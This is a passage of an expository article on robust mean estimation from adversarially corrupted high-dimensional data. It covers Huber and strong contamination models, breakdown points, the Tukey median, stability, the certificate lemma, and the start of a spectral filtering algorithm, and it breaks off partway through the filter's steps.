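# Robust estimation from adversarially corrupted data in high dimensions

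## What does it mean for an adversary to corrupt data?

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay accurate when part of the data does not come from the source the statistician assumed. This can happen innocently, as when a clerk mistypes an entry, a sensor fails, or the assumed bell curve fits the population only roughly. It can also be deliberate, as when someone adds fabricated records to the data a company uses to train a machine learning model. To cover all these cases, the theory assumes an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the data and uses it to do as much harm as the rules allow. An estimator that stays accurate against this adversary also stays accurate under any milder source of error that affects no more of the data.

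The problem is hard when data has many coordinates, as in genetic records or the inputs to a learning system. For decades, every known method for such data either took too long to run or lost accuracy as the number of coordinates grew. But the ideas are easiest to see with a single coordinate.

### One hundred readings

Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate the unknown centre of a Gaussian distribution from 100 readings. The distribution is in fact the standard one, a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The laboratory can use the mean, which is the sum of the readings divided by 100, or the median, which is the middle value when the readings are sorted. Chance typically moves either estimate by a little over 0.1. The figures below leave out that noise to show only the effect of corruption.

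Someone now picks five readings without looking at them and sets each to 1,000. The false values add 5,000 to the sum, so the mean jumps to about 50, while the median moves only to about 0.07. All five false values are larger than the genuine ones, so about 50 of the 95 genuine readings now lie below the median, and 50/95 of a standard Gaussian lies below about 0.07. If the false values had been a million, the mean would have been about 50,000 and the median would still have been about 0.07. As Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, an adversary can make the mean's error as large as it likes by moving just one reading far enough.

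An adversary who reads the data first can shift the median further. It deletes the five lowest readings and adds five high ones. The median is now where the 55th reading used to be, and 55% of a standard Gaussian lies below 0.13. Each replacement removes a point from below the middle and adds one above it, which nearly doubles the error in the median, though that error is still tiny compared with the error in the mean.

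*Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, bounds how far an adversary can shift any quantile of a sample. The q-quantile of a distribution is the value with a share q of the probability below it, so the median is the ½-quantile. Suppose the adversary replaces εn of the n data points, where ε is called the corruption fraction. The q-quantile of the corrupted sample then lies between the (q − ε)- and (q + ε)-quantiles of the true distribution, apart from sampling noise of order 1/√n.

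The proof is a counting argument. Let t be a threshold with slightly less than a share q − ε of the distribution below it. With high probability, at most (q − ε)n genuine readings fall below t. The adversary can move at most εn more points there, for a total of at most qn, so the q-quantile of the corrupted sample cannot drop below t. Counting the points above a threshold in the same way gives the upper bound. Quantiles near the centre of a Gaussian are almost evenly spaced, so for ε below 1/3 the median errs by at most a constant times ε + 1/√n, measured in standard deviations. Collecting more data reduces only the 1/√n term.

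### Data with many coordinates

A data point with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, and the mean of the data is the point obtained by averaging each coordinate. The usual measure of error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated mean and the true mean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each coordinate. Small errors in many coordinates can add up to a large distance. For example, an error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates gives a Euclidean error of 1.

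A table of numbers called the covariance matrix, Σ, describes the spread of such data. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate (the average squared distance from the mean), and its other entries measure how much pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. The matrix also gives the variance in any direction. If v is an arrow of length 1, projecting the data onto the line along v turns each point into a single number, and the variance of those numbers is vᵀΣv. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the data have variance 1.9 along the diagonal on which both increase and 0.1 along the perpendicular diagonal. The largest variance in any direction is the top eigenvalue of Σ. When Σ is the identity matrix, the variance is 1 in every direction and a Gaussian cloud of points is round.

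How often genuine points land far from the mean also matters. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's, meaning the chance of landing more than t standard deviations out falls at least as fast as e^(−ct²) for some positive constant c. Measurements confined to a fixed range are sub-Gaussian, but personal incomes are not. Light tails make false points easier to detect. A reading of 1,000 among standard Gaussian readings is clearly false, while a very large income may be genuine. Without any assumption about the clean data, an extreme value could be genuine or false.

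### What the adversary may do

Let D be the distribution of interest. Points from D are inliers, and points the adversary adds are outliers. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) classify adversaries by whether they see the inliers before acting and whether they can add points, remove them, or both.

In **Huber contamination**, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each data point comes from D with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a second distribution E, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. The adversary can choose any E, but it must do so before the sample is drawn, and it cannot remove genuine points.

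**Contamination in total variation distance** lets the adversary remove probability as well as add it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time are at distance 0.05. Proofs often use an equivalent definition, the smallest possible probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when the draws are allowed to depend on each other. The two coins can share a source of randomness so that they agree on 95% of tosses. In this model, the adversary replaces D with any distribution within distance ε of it, which means moving up to ε of the probability in D elsewhere. The sample is then drawn from the replacement, so the adversary still acts without seeing it.

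**Strong contamination** removes that last restriction. After n points are drawn from D, the adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The algorithm receives the resulting dataset with no marking of which points changed.

| Model | Sees the sample? | Adds points? | Deletes points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | No | Yes | No |
| Subtractive | No | No | Yes |
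| Total variation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the table's subtractive model, an adversary can remove a share ε of D but cannot add or alter anything. This does much less harm to a mean, because the adversary can exploit only the extremes already in the data. Deleting the five highest of the hundred Gaussian readings lowers the mean by about 0.11.

Most authors use "Huber contamination" only for the mixture model, but *Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), notes from an MIT course, uses it as another name for the strong model.

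In all the models that allow additions, ε must be below one half if the aim is a single correct answer. An adversary who controls half the data can fill it with points from another distribution D′, and then nobody can tell whether D or D′ is the genuine one.

### How far apart the models are

Every Huber contamination is also a contamination in total variation distance, since mixing a share ε of another distribution into D moves it by at most ε. Strong contamination covers the total variation model if the adversary may change slightly more than a share ε of the points. Points from D can be paired with points from its replacement so that each pair disagrees with probability at most ε, and the strong adversary can swap the point wherever a pair disagrees. This takes about εn swaps, and rarely many more in a large sample. A guarantee against strong contamination is therefore a guarantee against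 the other models too. It also applies when there is no adversary and the statistician assumes a Gaussian, but the true distribution is only close to one.

In the example of the hundred readings, the adversary gains almost nothing from seeing the sample. An adversary in the total variation model can move the lowest 5% of the distribution to the top without seeing the sample, which shifts the median to the same 0.13. The strong adversary can also choose its direction based on the sample, so if the genuine readings happen to give a median that is too high, it can push the median higher.

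Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, showed that this advantage is limited in general. Any algorithm that works on n points against an adversary who cannot see the sample can be protected against one who can, by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on n points drawn from it at random. The adversary sees the larger sample but cannot know which points will be drawn, so it loses nearly all the advantage of seeing the data. The larger sample needs to be only polynomially bigger than n, but their bound grows as n⁴, which is a trillion for a thousand points, so the result is more theoretical than practical, though they do advise practitioners to try subsampling. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. They prove that, to estimate how many of m possible values a uniform distribution uses, roughly √m points suffice when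 the adversary deletes points without seeing the sample, and roughly m are necessary when it sees the sample first.

Their theorem compares adversaries with the same powers to add and delete, so it doesn't settle how Huber contamination compares with total variation. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, answered this for the problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to constant factors, the number of points needed under total variation contamination at level ε is at least the number for Huber contamination at ε and at most the number for Huber contamination at 2ε. Doubling ε can greatly increase the number of points needed. For some pairs of distributions they constructed, a far smaller relative change in ε multiplies the required sample size n by a power of n. None of these comparisons guarantees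 that two models are equally easy for a fast algorithm at the same ε.

### Corrupted training data and altered inputs

In machine learning, the sample is the training set, and changing it to alter the trained model's behavior is called data poisoning. Bahng and Zhang describe strong contamination as a natural model of such an attack, since the attacker may well be able to inspect the dataset before adding to it.

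Other attacks leave the training data alone and alter the inputs to a finished model, for example by changing a few pixels of a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers also use the word "robustness" for resistance to these attacks. The attacker may alter every input it submits, usually by a small amount, and the harm is a wrong prediction on that input rather than a wrong estimate from a sample. Contamination models limit the number of false points in the sample but let those points take any value, so theorems about them do not apply to inputs altered after training. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger. It involves both training and later inputs, but only the planting counts as corruption in the sense used here.

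### The breakdown point

Classical robust statistics often judged estimators by their breakdown point. An estimator's maximum bias at ε is the farthest its output can move when a share ε of a clean distribution is corrupted. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which the maximum bias becomes infinite. The mean has breakdown point 0, because any share of outliers, however small, can move it arbitrarily far. The median has breakdown point ½, the highest possible for a reasonable estimator.

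This difference between the two is real but crude, because the breakdown point records only whether the error is finite. Under Huber contamination of a standard Gaussian, outliers can move the median by about 0.01 when ε is 1%, about 1 when ε is 40%, and about 2 when ε is 49%. The breakdown point does not distinguish among these errors. Taken literally, the definition also implies that an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero never breaks down.

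In high dimensions, the breakdown point can rank a less accurate estimator above a more accurate one. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* compares two generalisations of the median on spherical Gaussian data. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, has breakdown point ½ in every dimension, but its Euclidean error can be of order ε√d. With 1% of outliers placed far out along the diagonal, each coordinate is off by only 0.013, but the total error is about 1.3 in 10,000 dimensions and 13 in a million. The Tukey median is a point chosen to be central in all directions at once. In two or more dimensions, its breakdown point is only 1/3 when the adversary adds points, but its error is of order ε in any dimension. An error bound, which limits the distance from the truth for each ε, ranks the Tukey median higher, and the newer algorithmic work uses this standard.

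### From Tukey to algorithms

Astronomers had long known that real measurements do not quite follow a Gaussian. Simon Newcomb modelled errors with mixtures of Gaussians in 1886, and Arthur Eddington noticed in 1914 that the theoretically best measure of spread could do worse in practice than a cruder one. The statistician John Tukey turned such observations into a research problem in 1960, with a survey of sampling from contaminated distributions. He showed how badly some conventional procedures perform when the data depart from a Gaussian in ways that look minor, and argued that contaminated distributions were the most important kind of non-normality to explore.

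Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, worked out the theory for contaminated Gaussians and found estimators between the mean and the median that are the most robust in a precise large-sample sense. They treat readings near the centre much as the mean does and limit the influence of distant ones. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credited the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. Hampel himself contributed the breakdown point and the influence function, which measures how a vanishingly small contamination at a given point affects an estimate.

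This work and what followed it settled much of what is possible in principle, but Huber himself complained that the effort of computing the known robust estimates grew exponentially with the dimension. In 2016, two groups independently published polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the data. One group was Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala. The other was Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2019 as *Robust Estimators in High-Dimensions Without the Computational Intractability*. Their algorithm for the mean was the first fast one with an error from corruption that does not grow with d.

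## How accurate can any estimator be, and why do the classical ones fail in high dimensions?

If the adversary controls a fixed share ε of the data, no estimator can guarantee an error below a certain limit, even with an unlimited sample. This limit is small and does not grow with the number of coordinates d. The classical estimators either have errors larger than this limit by a factor of order √d or take too long to compute when d is large.

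### Two Gaussians that no estimator can tell apart

Suppose the data come from one of two round Gaussians, with means μ₁ and μ₂. With enough clean data, we could tell which. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows how an adversary limited to Huber contamination can prevent this. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the densities of the two Gaussians. If the first Gaussian is the true one, the adversary places outliers where φ₂ is higher than φ₁, in proportion to the difference. If the second is the true one, it does the reverse. In both cases, the density of the observed data at each point is (1 − ε) times the larger of φ₁ and φ₂. The two corrupted distributions are identical, so no amount of data can reveal which mean is the true one.

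The adversary has exactly enough outliers for this when the total variation distance between the two Gaussians is ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, the means are then 0.132 standard deviations apart, so any estimate is at least 0.066 standard deviations from one of them. The median of the hundred readings moved by the same amount when someone set five of them to 1,000, so in one dimension no estimator can guarantee a smaller error than the median against this adversary.

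An adversary who can also remove probability can do something even simpler and replace either Gaussian with the average of the two. This works whenever the Gaussians are within 2ε of each other in total variation distance, and it raises the unavoidable error to 0.126. The median again matches this error, since deleting the five lowest readings and adding five high ones moved the median by 0.13.

The same construction works in any dimension, because the adversary needs only two means a short distance apart on some line. Corruption therefore causes an unavoidable error of order ε for every d. Random sampling adds an error of order √(d/n), as it does for clean data. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) proved in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that the larger of these two terms is the best order of error that any estimator can guarantee for a round Gaussian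 under Huber contamination. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, both terms equal 0.05 at n = 4 million. Collecting 4 billion points instead would cut the sampling error to 0.0016 but leave the corruption error at 0.05.

### Heavier tails, larger errors

The error can be unlimited if nothing is assumed about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which the mean x of each possible distribution occurs with probability ε, and every other exact value has probability zero. With clean data, the first value to appear twice must be the mean. But an adversary who deletes every copy of x removes all information about it.

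For milder families of distributions, the unavoidable error depends on how far the adversary can shift the mean while keeping the data plausible. Moving a fraction ε of the probability out to a distance t shifts the mean by about εt. The result looks like a clean distribution if the assumed tails allow a fraction ε of genuine points at distance t, so the tail assumption limits t.

If we assume only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the moved points can contribute about σ² to the variance, so εt² can be as large as σ². Then t can be σ/√ε, and the mean can shift by εt = σ√ε. A bound on the k-th moment, the average of the k-th power of the distance from the mean along any direction, limits εtᵏ. In units of the standard deviation, t can then be of order ε^(−1/k) and the shift of order ε^(1−1/k). Sub-Gaussian tails fall like e^(−ct²), which equals ε when t is of order √log(1/ε),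 so the shift is of order ε√log(1/ε).

Lai and colleagues illustrate the case k = 4 with two simple distributions. The first takes the values −σ and σ with equal probability, so its mean is 0. The second is the same except that, with probability ε, it takes the value σ/ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.05, the second distribution takes a value of only 2.1σ with that probability, and its mean is 0.106σ. A statistician who sees data from the second distribution cannot tell whether it is clean or whether an adversary has added 5% outliers to data from the first.

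The limit on error is smallest for a Gaussian because its shape is fixed. Fattening one tail would make the distribution non-Gaussian. Two Gaussians with different means also differ near their centres, where there is plenty of data to compare.

The table lists the smallest possible error under each assumption, in standard deviations and up to a constant factor. Logarithms are natural.

| Assumption about the clean data | Optimal error | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
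|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Bounded k-th moments (here k = 4) | ε^(1−1/k) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Reducing the corruption from 5% to 1% divides the error by five for a Gaussian, but by about 2.2 when only the covariance is bounded. Setting k = 2 in the third row gives the last row, and larger k brings the error closer to ε.

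In one dimension, a trimmed mean achieves the last three rates. It discards slightly more than a fraction ε of the points at each end and averages the rest. Any outliers that survive lie within the range of ordinary genuine points, so they can shift the average by at most about ε times the width of that range. The median does not work for these families because they include skewed distributions, whose median differs from their mean even without corruption.

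### The estimators that are quick to compute

The coordinate-wise median is fast to compute, but its error can be of order ε√d. Chen and colleagues measure this weakness by how many outliers an estimator can handle before corruption, rather than chance, dominates its error. That number is of order √n for the coordinate-wise median and √(dn) for the best estimators. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, and ignoring constants, the median can handle 1,000 outliers and the best estimators 100,000.

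The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the data points. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. It is quick to compute because the sum is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. But outliers can again move it by about ε√d. Each data point in effect pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is, and the geometric median is where these forces balance. If all the outliers lie far away in one direction, they pull that way with a total force of ε. The inliers pull the estimate back, but in high dimensions almost all their force points sideways. A typical inlier is about √d from the centre, so once the estimate has moved a distance t, only a fraction of about t/√d of the inlier's pull is directed back towards the centre. The forces balance when t is about ε√d/(1 − ε), which is 5.3 for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05. Lai and colleagues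 prove a bound of this order for a Gaussian that is flat in the direction of the outliers.

Discarding points that are suspiciously far from the centre and averaging the rest removes wild values such as the readings of 1,000, but it misses outliers that are no farther out than the inliers. In high dimensions, the inliers are themselves far from the centre. The squared distance of a standard Gaussian point from its mean is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so with 10,000 coordinates nearly every genuine point is between 97 and 103 from the mean. An adversary can put all its outliers at distance 100 in the same direction. A test based on distance can't remove them without removing the genuine points too, and if they make up 5% of the data, they shift the mean by 5.

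Diakonikolas and Kane observe that an estimator doesn't need to find every outlier. If the adversary scatters its outliers at distance 100 from the mean in random directions, they may be impossible to distinguish from the inliers, but they also nearly cancel out. Among 4 million points, 200,000 scattered outliers would shift the mean by only about 0.01. The outliers that matter are those displaced in the same direction, v. They are obvious when the data are projected onto v, because nearly all the inliers land within 4 of the mean and the outliers land 100 away. The difficulty is finding v. The algorithms of 2016 look for a direction in which the outliers have inflated the variance, while the older accurate methods search through all directions.

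### The Tukey median

The Tukey median generalises the median to higher dimensions. It is the location with the greatest depth, where a location's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat boundary through it can cut off. A location at the edge of the data has a depth near 0, and the centre of a round Gaussian has depth ½.

A counting argument shows why outliers cannot move the Tukey median far. If we ignore sampling error and assume that a share ε of the data are outliers and the rest are Gaussian, any boundary through the true mean has half the inliers on each side. The true mean therefore has depth at least (1 − ε)/2, and the Tukey median is at least as deep. This means that the boundary through the Tukey median, perpendicular to the line joining it to the true mean, has at least (1 − ε)/2 of all the data on the side away from the true mean. At most ε of the data can be outliers,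 so at least a share ½ − ε/(1 − ε) of the inliers lie on that side. For ε = 0.05 that share is 44.7%, which puts the boundary no more than 0.13 standard deviations from the true mean. This bound does not depend on the dimension d. The argument requires ½ − ε/(1 − ε) to be positive, which holds only when ε is below 1/3, the breakdown point of the Tukey median.

With a finite sample, random variation adds a term of order √(d/n) to the error. Chen and colleagues proved the full bound for the Tukey median under Huber contamination, to their knowledge the first such bound, and showed that its order is the best possible.

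The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute in general. A fast method that works on every dataset would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Heuristics can approximate it, but they become less accurate as the dimension grows. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar depth-based estimator for covariance matrices, which they consider practical only up to about ten dimensions.

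### Checking a net of directions

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more direct method with the same order of error. It uses a net, a finite set of directions chosen so that every possible direction is close to one in the set. For each direction in the net, the median of the projected data estimates the mean's position along that direction to within order ε. The method then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find a point whose projections are all within order ε of these medians. The true mean satisfies the same constraints, so the two points differ by at most order ε along every direction in the net. Some direction in the net is close to that of the line joining the two points, so the distance between them is also of order ε. For other families of distributions, replacing the median with the trimmed mean gives the remaining rates in the table.

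This requires a modest number of samples, of order d/ε² for the Gaussian, but a long running time, because the number of directions in the net must be exponential in d. If the net had 2^d directions, there would be about 10¹⁵ of them for 50 coordinates, and a 3,011-digit number of them for 10,000 coordinates.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage from Huber's 1997 retrospective on the field. In it, Huber distinguished algorithms designed to prove a theorem from those that people could use on "medium sized regression problems", for which he suggested a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. He thought this requirement seemed to rule out all the recently proposed techniques. Huber was writing about regression, but the estimators of means and covariances had the same problem.

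With d = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and constant factors ignored, the fast classical estimators have an error of ε√d = 5, while polynomial-time algorithms published since 2016 reach ε√log(1/ε) ≈ 0.09. A Gaussian whose estimated mean is off by 5 barely overlaps with the true one, since the total variation distance between them is 0.99. An error of 0.09 gives a distance under 0.04.

The hardness of computing the Tukey median concerns the worst possible dataset, so the new algorithms do not contradict it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues point out that when most of the data come from a Gaussian, the Tukey median and any other accurate estimate must both be close to the true mean, and so to each other. The algorithms in effect approximate the Tukey median on the kind of data statisticians wanted it for.

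### Does seeing the sample help the adversary?

An adversary is adaptive if it sees the sample before corrupting it, and oblivious if it must choose its corruptions before seeing the sample. For estimating the mean of a Gaussian, seeing the sample lets the adversary increase the error by at most a constant factor. This is because the lower bound of order ε holds even for an oblivious adversary that only adds points, and the estimator based on a net of directions achieves error of the same order against an adaptive adversary that also deletes them.

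The number of points needed does not change much either. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) note that estimating the mean to within α takes on the order of d/α² points against either adversary, and that the same pattern holds in other problems, including covariance estimation and linear regression. They found an exception in mean testing, where the task is only to decide whether the mean is zero or at least α from zero. Researchers had come to expect that protecting against adaptive adversaries takes essentially no extra data.

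Without corruption, testing whether the mean is zero takes only about √d/α² points, far fewer than estimating it. The standard test computes the length of the sample mean and rejects zero if it is too long. A single false point can fool this test, even after all the obvious outliers have been removed. For example, take 400 points in 10,000 dimensions and α = 1. If the true mean is zero, the squared length of the sample mean is about 25, purely by chance, and typically varies by 0.35. A true mean of length 1 would raise it to about 26. An adversary who sees the data can compute the sample mean's direction and replace one point with another at distance 100 in that direction. Genuine points typically lie at about that distance too, but this one raises the squared length to about 27.5. An oblivious adversary doesn't know the direction, so a point it places at the same distance will almost always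 be nearly at right angles to the sample mean and change the squared length by less than 0.1.

Better tests resist both adversaries, but an advantage for the adaptive one remains. Up to logarithmic factors, and for ε somewhat smaller than α, the number of points needed against an adaptive adversary is the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴. Against an oblivious adversary, Canonne and colleagues proved that it is the largest of three terms:

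- √d/α²
- dε³/α⁴
- the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α²

With a million coordinates, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms, testing requires 100,000 points when the data are clean, about 215,000 against an oblivious adversary and a million against an adaptive one. Estimating the mean would require 100 million. The gap between the two adversaries persists even when the adaptive one can only add points, so it comes from seeing the sample, not from being able to delete points.

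The test that achieves the lower number of samples is not fast. Canonne and colleagues also give a fast test that succeeds with the higher number against adaptive adversaries, and evidence that no fast test can succeed with fewer samples, even under Huber contamination.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret may partly protect an organisation from data poisoning. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their equivalence theorem that private data gives little more robustness than public data. These positions are compatible because the theorem ignores polynomial factors in the sample size, and secrecy saves such a factor in mean testing. In the example above, secrecy reduces the required sample about fivefold. Protecting the oblivious test by random subsampling would require more than 10²¹ points under the theorem's n⁴ bound, so a test designed for adaptive adversaries is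 a far better choice.

The theorem's bound also grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of values the adversary can change a point to. If the adversary can only delete points, that number is 2 and has no real effect. For data with d coordinates, the logarithm is roughly d times the number of bits stored per coordinate. If the number of values is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee. Blanc and Valiant cite a later construction of a learning task on an infinite domain in which a finite sample is enough when the adversary adds points without seeing the data, but no finite sample is enough when it sees the data first.

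## How does an efficient algorithm find the mean of corrupted data?

Outliers that shift the mean of a dataset also raise its variance along the direction of the shift. An algorithm can therefore look for outliers in the direction where the data vary most, which is quick to compute. This avoids the search through all directions that makes the Tukey median so slow. If the variance is ordinary in every direction, any remaining outliers do little harm, and the plain mean is accurate.

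Both groups that published fast algorithms in 2016 relied on this fact. Diakonikolas and colleagues used it in a filter, which deletes suspicious points, and in a slower method that weights each point. Lai and colleagues used it in an algorithm that repeatedly splits the space in half.

### How a shift in the mean raises the variance

Suppose 10,000 points in 400 dimensions come from a Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, and an adversary replaces 500 of them, so ε = 0.05. The adversary puts all 500 outliers in the same direction v, at a genuine point's typical distance from the mean, √400 = 20. The outliers shift the sample mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1.

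Along v, the inliers have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers all sit at 20. The variance of two groups combined is the weighted average of their variances, plus a term for the gap between their means. Here the combined variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 19.95.

In clean data the variance would be 1 in every direction, apart from sampling error. The top eigenvalue of a clean sample's covariance matrix is somewhat above 1, because it is the variance in the direction where the sample happens to vary most. For n Gaussian points in d dimensions it is close to (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.44 in this example. A variance of about 20 is far above that.

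The adversary can make the outliers less conspicuous by moving them closer to the mean:

| Distance of the outliers | Shift in the mean | Variance in their direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 19.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.70 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.14 |

The outliers are not detected at distance 2, because chance alone produces a variance of 1.44 in some direction of the clean data. But these outliers shift the mean by only 0.1, which is less than the sampling error of about √(d/n) = 0.2.

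If a fraction ε of the points are outliers and they shift the mean by s, they must lie an average of s/ε from the mean of the other points, along the direction of the shift. They add at least about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance in that direction. The smaller the share of outliers, the farther out they must be to cause a given shift, and the more variance they add.

Spreading the outliers over many directions doesn't help the adversary much. Suppose it forms 50 groups of ten, each at distance 20 in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Each group adds only 0.4 to the variance in its own direction, but it shifts the mean by only 0.02. Because the shifts are perpendicular, together they move the mean by 0.02 × √50 ≈ 0.14.

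The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) calls this effect a "spectral signature" because the eigenvalues of a matrix make up its spectrum. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which belongs to its largest eigenvalue, is the direction of largest variance. A simple way to find it is to multiply a random vector by the matrix repeatedly, rescaling the result each time. The vector gradually turns towards the top eigenvector.

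### Stability

The calculation above assumed that the surviving inliers still have mean 0 and variance 1. A strong adversary also chooses which genuine points to delete, so the analysis relies on stability, which guarantees that no such choice changes the inliers' mean or variance much.

*Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the second chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, defines stability for data with identity covariance. A finite set S is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to a point μ, for some δ ≥ ε, if two conditions hold for every direction v of length 1 and every subset S′ that contains at least a share 1 − ε of S:

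- **Mean condition:** the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ lies between −δ and δ.
- **Variance condition:** the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ lies between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

The expression v·(x − μ) is the position of x along v, measured from μ. If the clean data have a known covariance Σ other than the identity, multiplying each point by Σ^(−1/2) makes their covariance the identity.

For an unlimited sample from a standard Gaussian with ε = 0.05, deleting the top 5% along some direction shifts the mean most, by 0.109. Deleting the outermost 2.5% at each end changes the variance most, reducing it from 1 to 0.76. Both conditions hold with δ = 0.11, because the mean changes by less than 0.11 and the variance by less than 0.11²/0.05 = 0.242.

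Heavier tails make δ larger, because deleting points in the tails changes the mean more. The textbook chapter gives a δ of the same order as the optimal error for three families: sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, data with identity covariance and bounded k-th moments, and data with bounded covariance. An algorithm with an error of order δ is therefore optimal for these families up to a constant factor.

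A random sample can satisfy the conditions for every large subset, despite the huge number of ways to delete 500 points out of 10,000. In any one direction, the worst deletion removes points from the tails, so it is enough that the sample's tails resemble the distribution's in every direction. For sub-Gaussian data, this happens with high probability once n is of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

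In the running example, d/ε² is 160,000 but the sample has only 10,000 points, so its δ is larger than the Gaussian's 0.11. The mean of the full sample is already about 0.2 from the true mean, so the mean condition fails for any δ below that distance.

If we assume only that the covariance is bounded, even a large sample may not be stable. A distribution can produce an enormous value with probability 1/n, and one such point is enough to violate the variance condition. But with high probability, the sample contains a stable subset of at least a 1 − ε fraction of its points. The proofs treat that subset as the clean data and the remaining genuine points as outliers.

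### The certificate lemma

If the original data are stable, an algorithm can check the mean of a corrupted dataset without knowing which points are false. Let S be (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ, with ε at most 1/3, and let T be the dataset after an adversary has replaced at most a fraction ε of S. By the certificate lemma, if the top eigenvalue of the covariance of T is at most 1 + λ, for some λ ≥ 0, then the mean of T is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of μ, where O(…) means "at most a constant times".

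To prove it, let μ_in and Σ_in be the mean and covariance of the inliers that remain in T, and let μ_out and Σ_out be those of the outliers. Let D be the distance between μ_in and μ_out. The covariance of T is then

Σ_T = (1 − ε)Σ_in + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)(μ_in − μ_out)(μ_in − μ_out)ᵀ.

This is the formula for the variance of two combined groups, written for all directions at once. Apply it along the line that joins μ_in to μ_out:

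- The left side is at most 1 + λ, because no direction has a variance above the top eigenvalue.
- The inliers contribute at least (1 − ε)(1 − O(δ²/ε)), by the variance condition.
- The spread of the outliers around their own mean contributes zero or more.
- The gap between the two means contributes ε(1 − ε)D².

Since δ is at least ε, the factor 1 − ε in the inliers' term costs no more than δ²/ε. Putting the pieces together gives

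1 + λ ≥ 1 − O(δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)D².

So D² is at most of order δ²/ε² + λ/ε, and D is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε).

The mean of T equals μ_in + ε(μ_out − μ_in), so its distance from μ is at most the distance from μ_in to μ plus εD. The first term is at most δ by the mean condition, and the second is O(δ + √(ελ)). Their sum is therefore O(δ + √(ελ)), which is the bound in the lemma.

The term √(ελ) covers outliers that raise the variance by λ. The 50 groups of ten outliers fit it exactly, since √(0.05 × 0.4) = 0.14. The term δ covers an adversary that leaves the variance unchanged. For example, if the data are standard Gaussian, an adversary can delete the outermost 5% along some direction, which lowers the variance there, and then add 5% outliers at distance 2.4. This restores the variance to 1 but moves the mean by 0.12.

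The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) gives a version with explicit constants. If the clean sample has variance at most 2 in every direction, the mean of the corrupted data is within (2√ε + √(ε × top eigenvalue))/(1 − ε) of the clean sample's mean. In the running example, a top eigenvalue of 20 gives a bound of 1.5, while the actual shift is 1. A top eigenvalue of 1.44 gives a bound of 0.75.

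The mean condition alone is called "resilience", and it would be enough if computing time were unlimited. An algorithm could then search for any large subset of T that satisfies it. That subset would share most of its points with the clean data, so the two means would be close. But researchers believe that no fast algorithm can reach an error of order δ from resilience alone, and the textbook chapter gives δ/√ε as the error that fast algorithms can reach. Adding the variance condition lets a fast algorithm reach an error of order δ, because it can compute eigenvalues quickly but can't quickly check every large subset.

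### The filter

If the top eigenvalue is too large, the mean may be wrong, but the top eigenvector now points to a direction in which outliers lie far from everything else. The filter deletes points along that direction and tries again. This version needs to know only ε and δ:

1. Discard points far outside the cloud, such as those more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the top eigenvalue and the top eigenvector v.
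3. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + 8δ²/ε, return the mean and stop.
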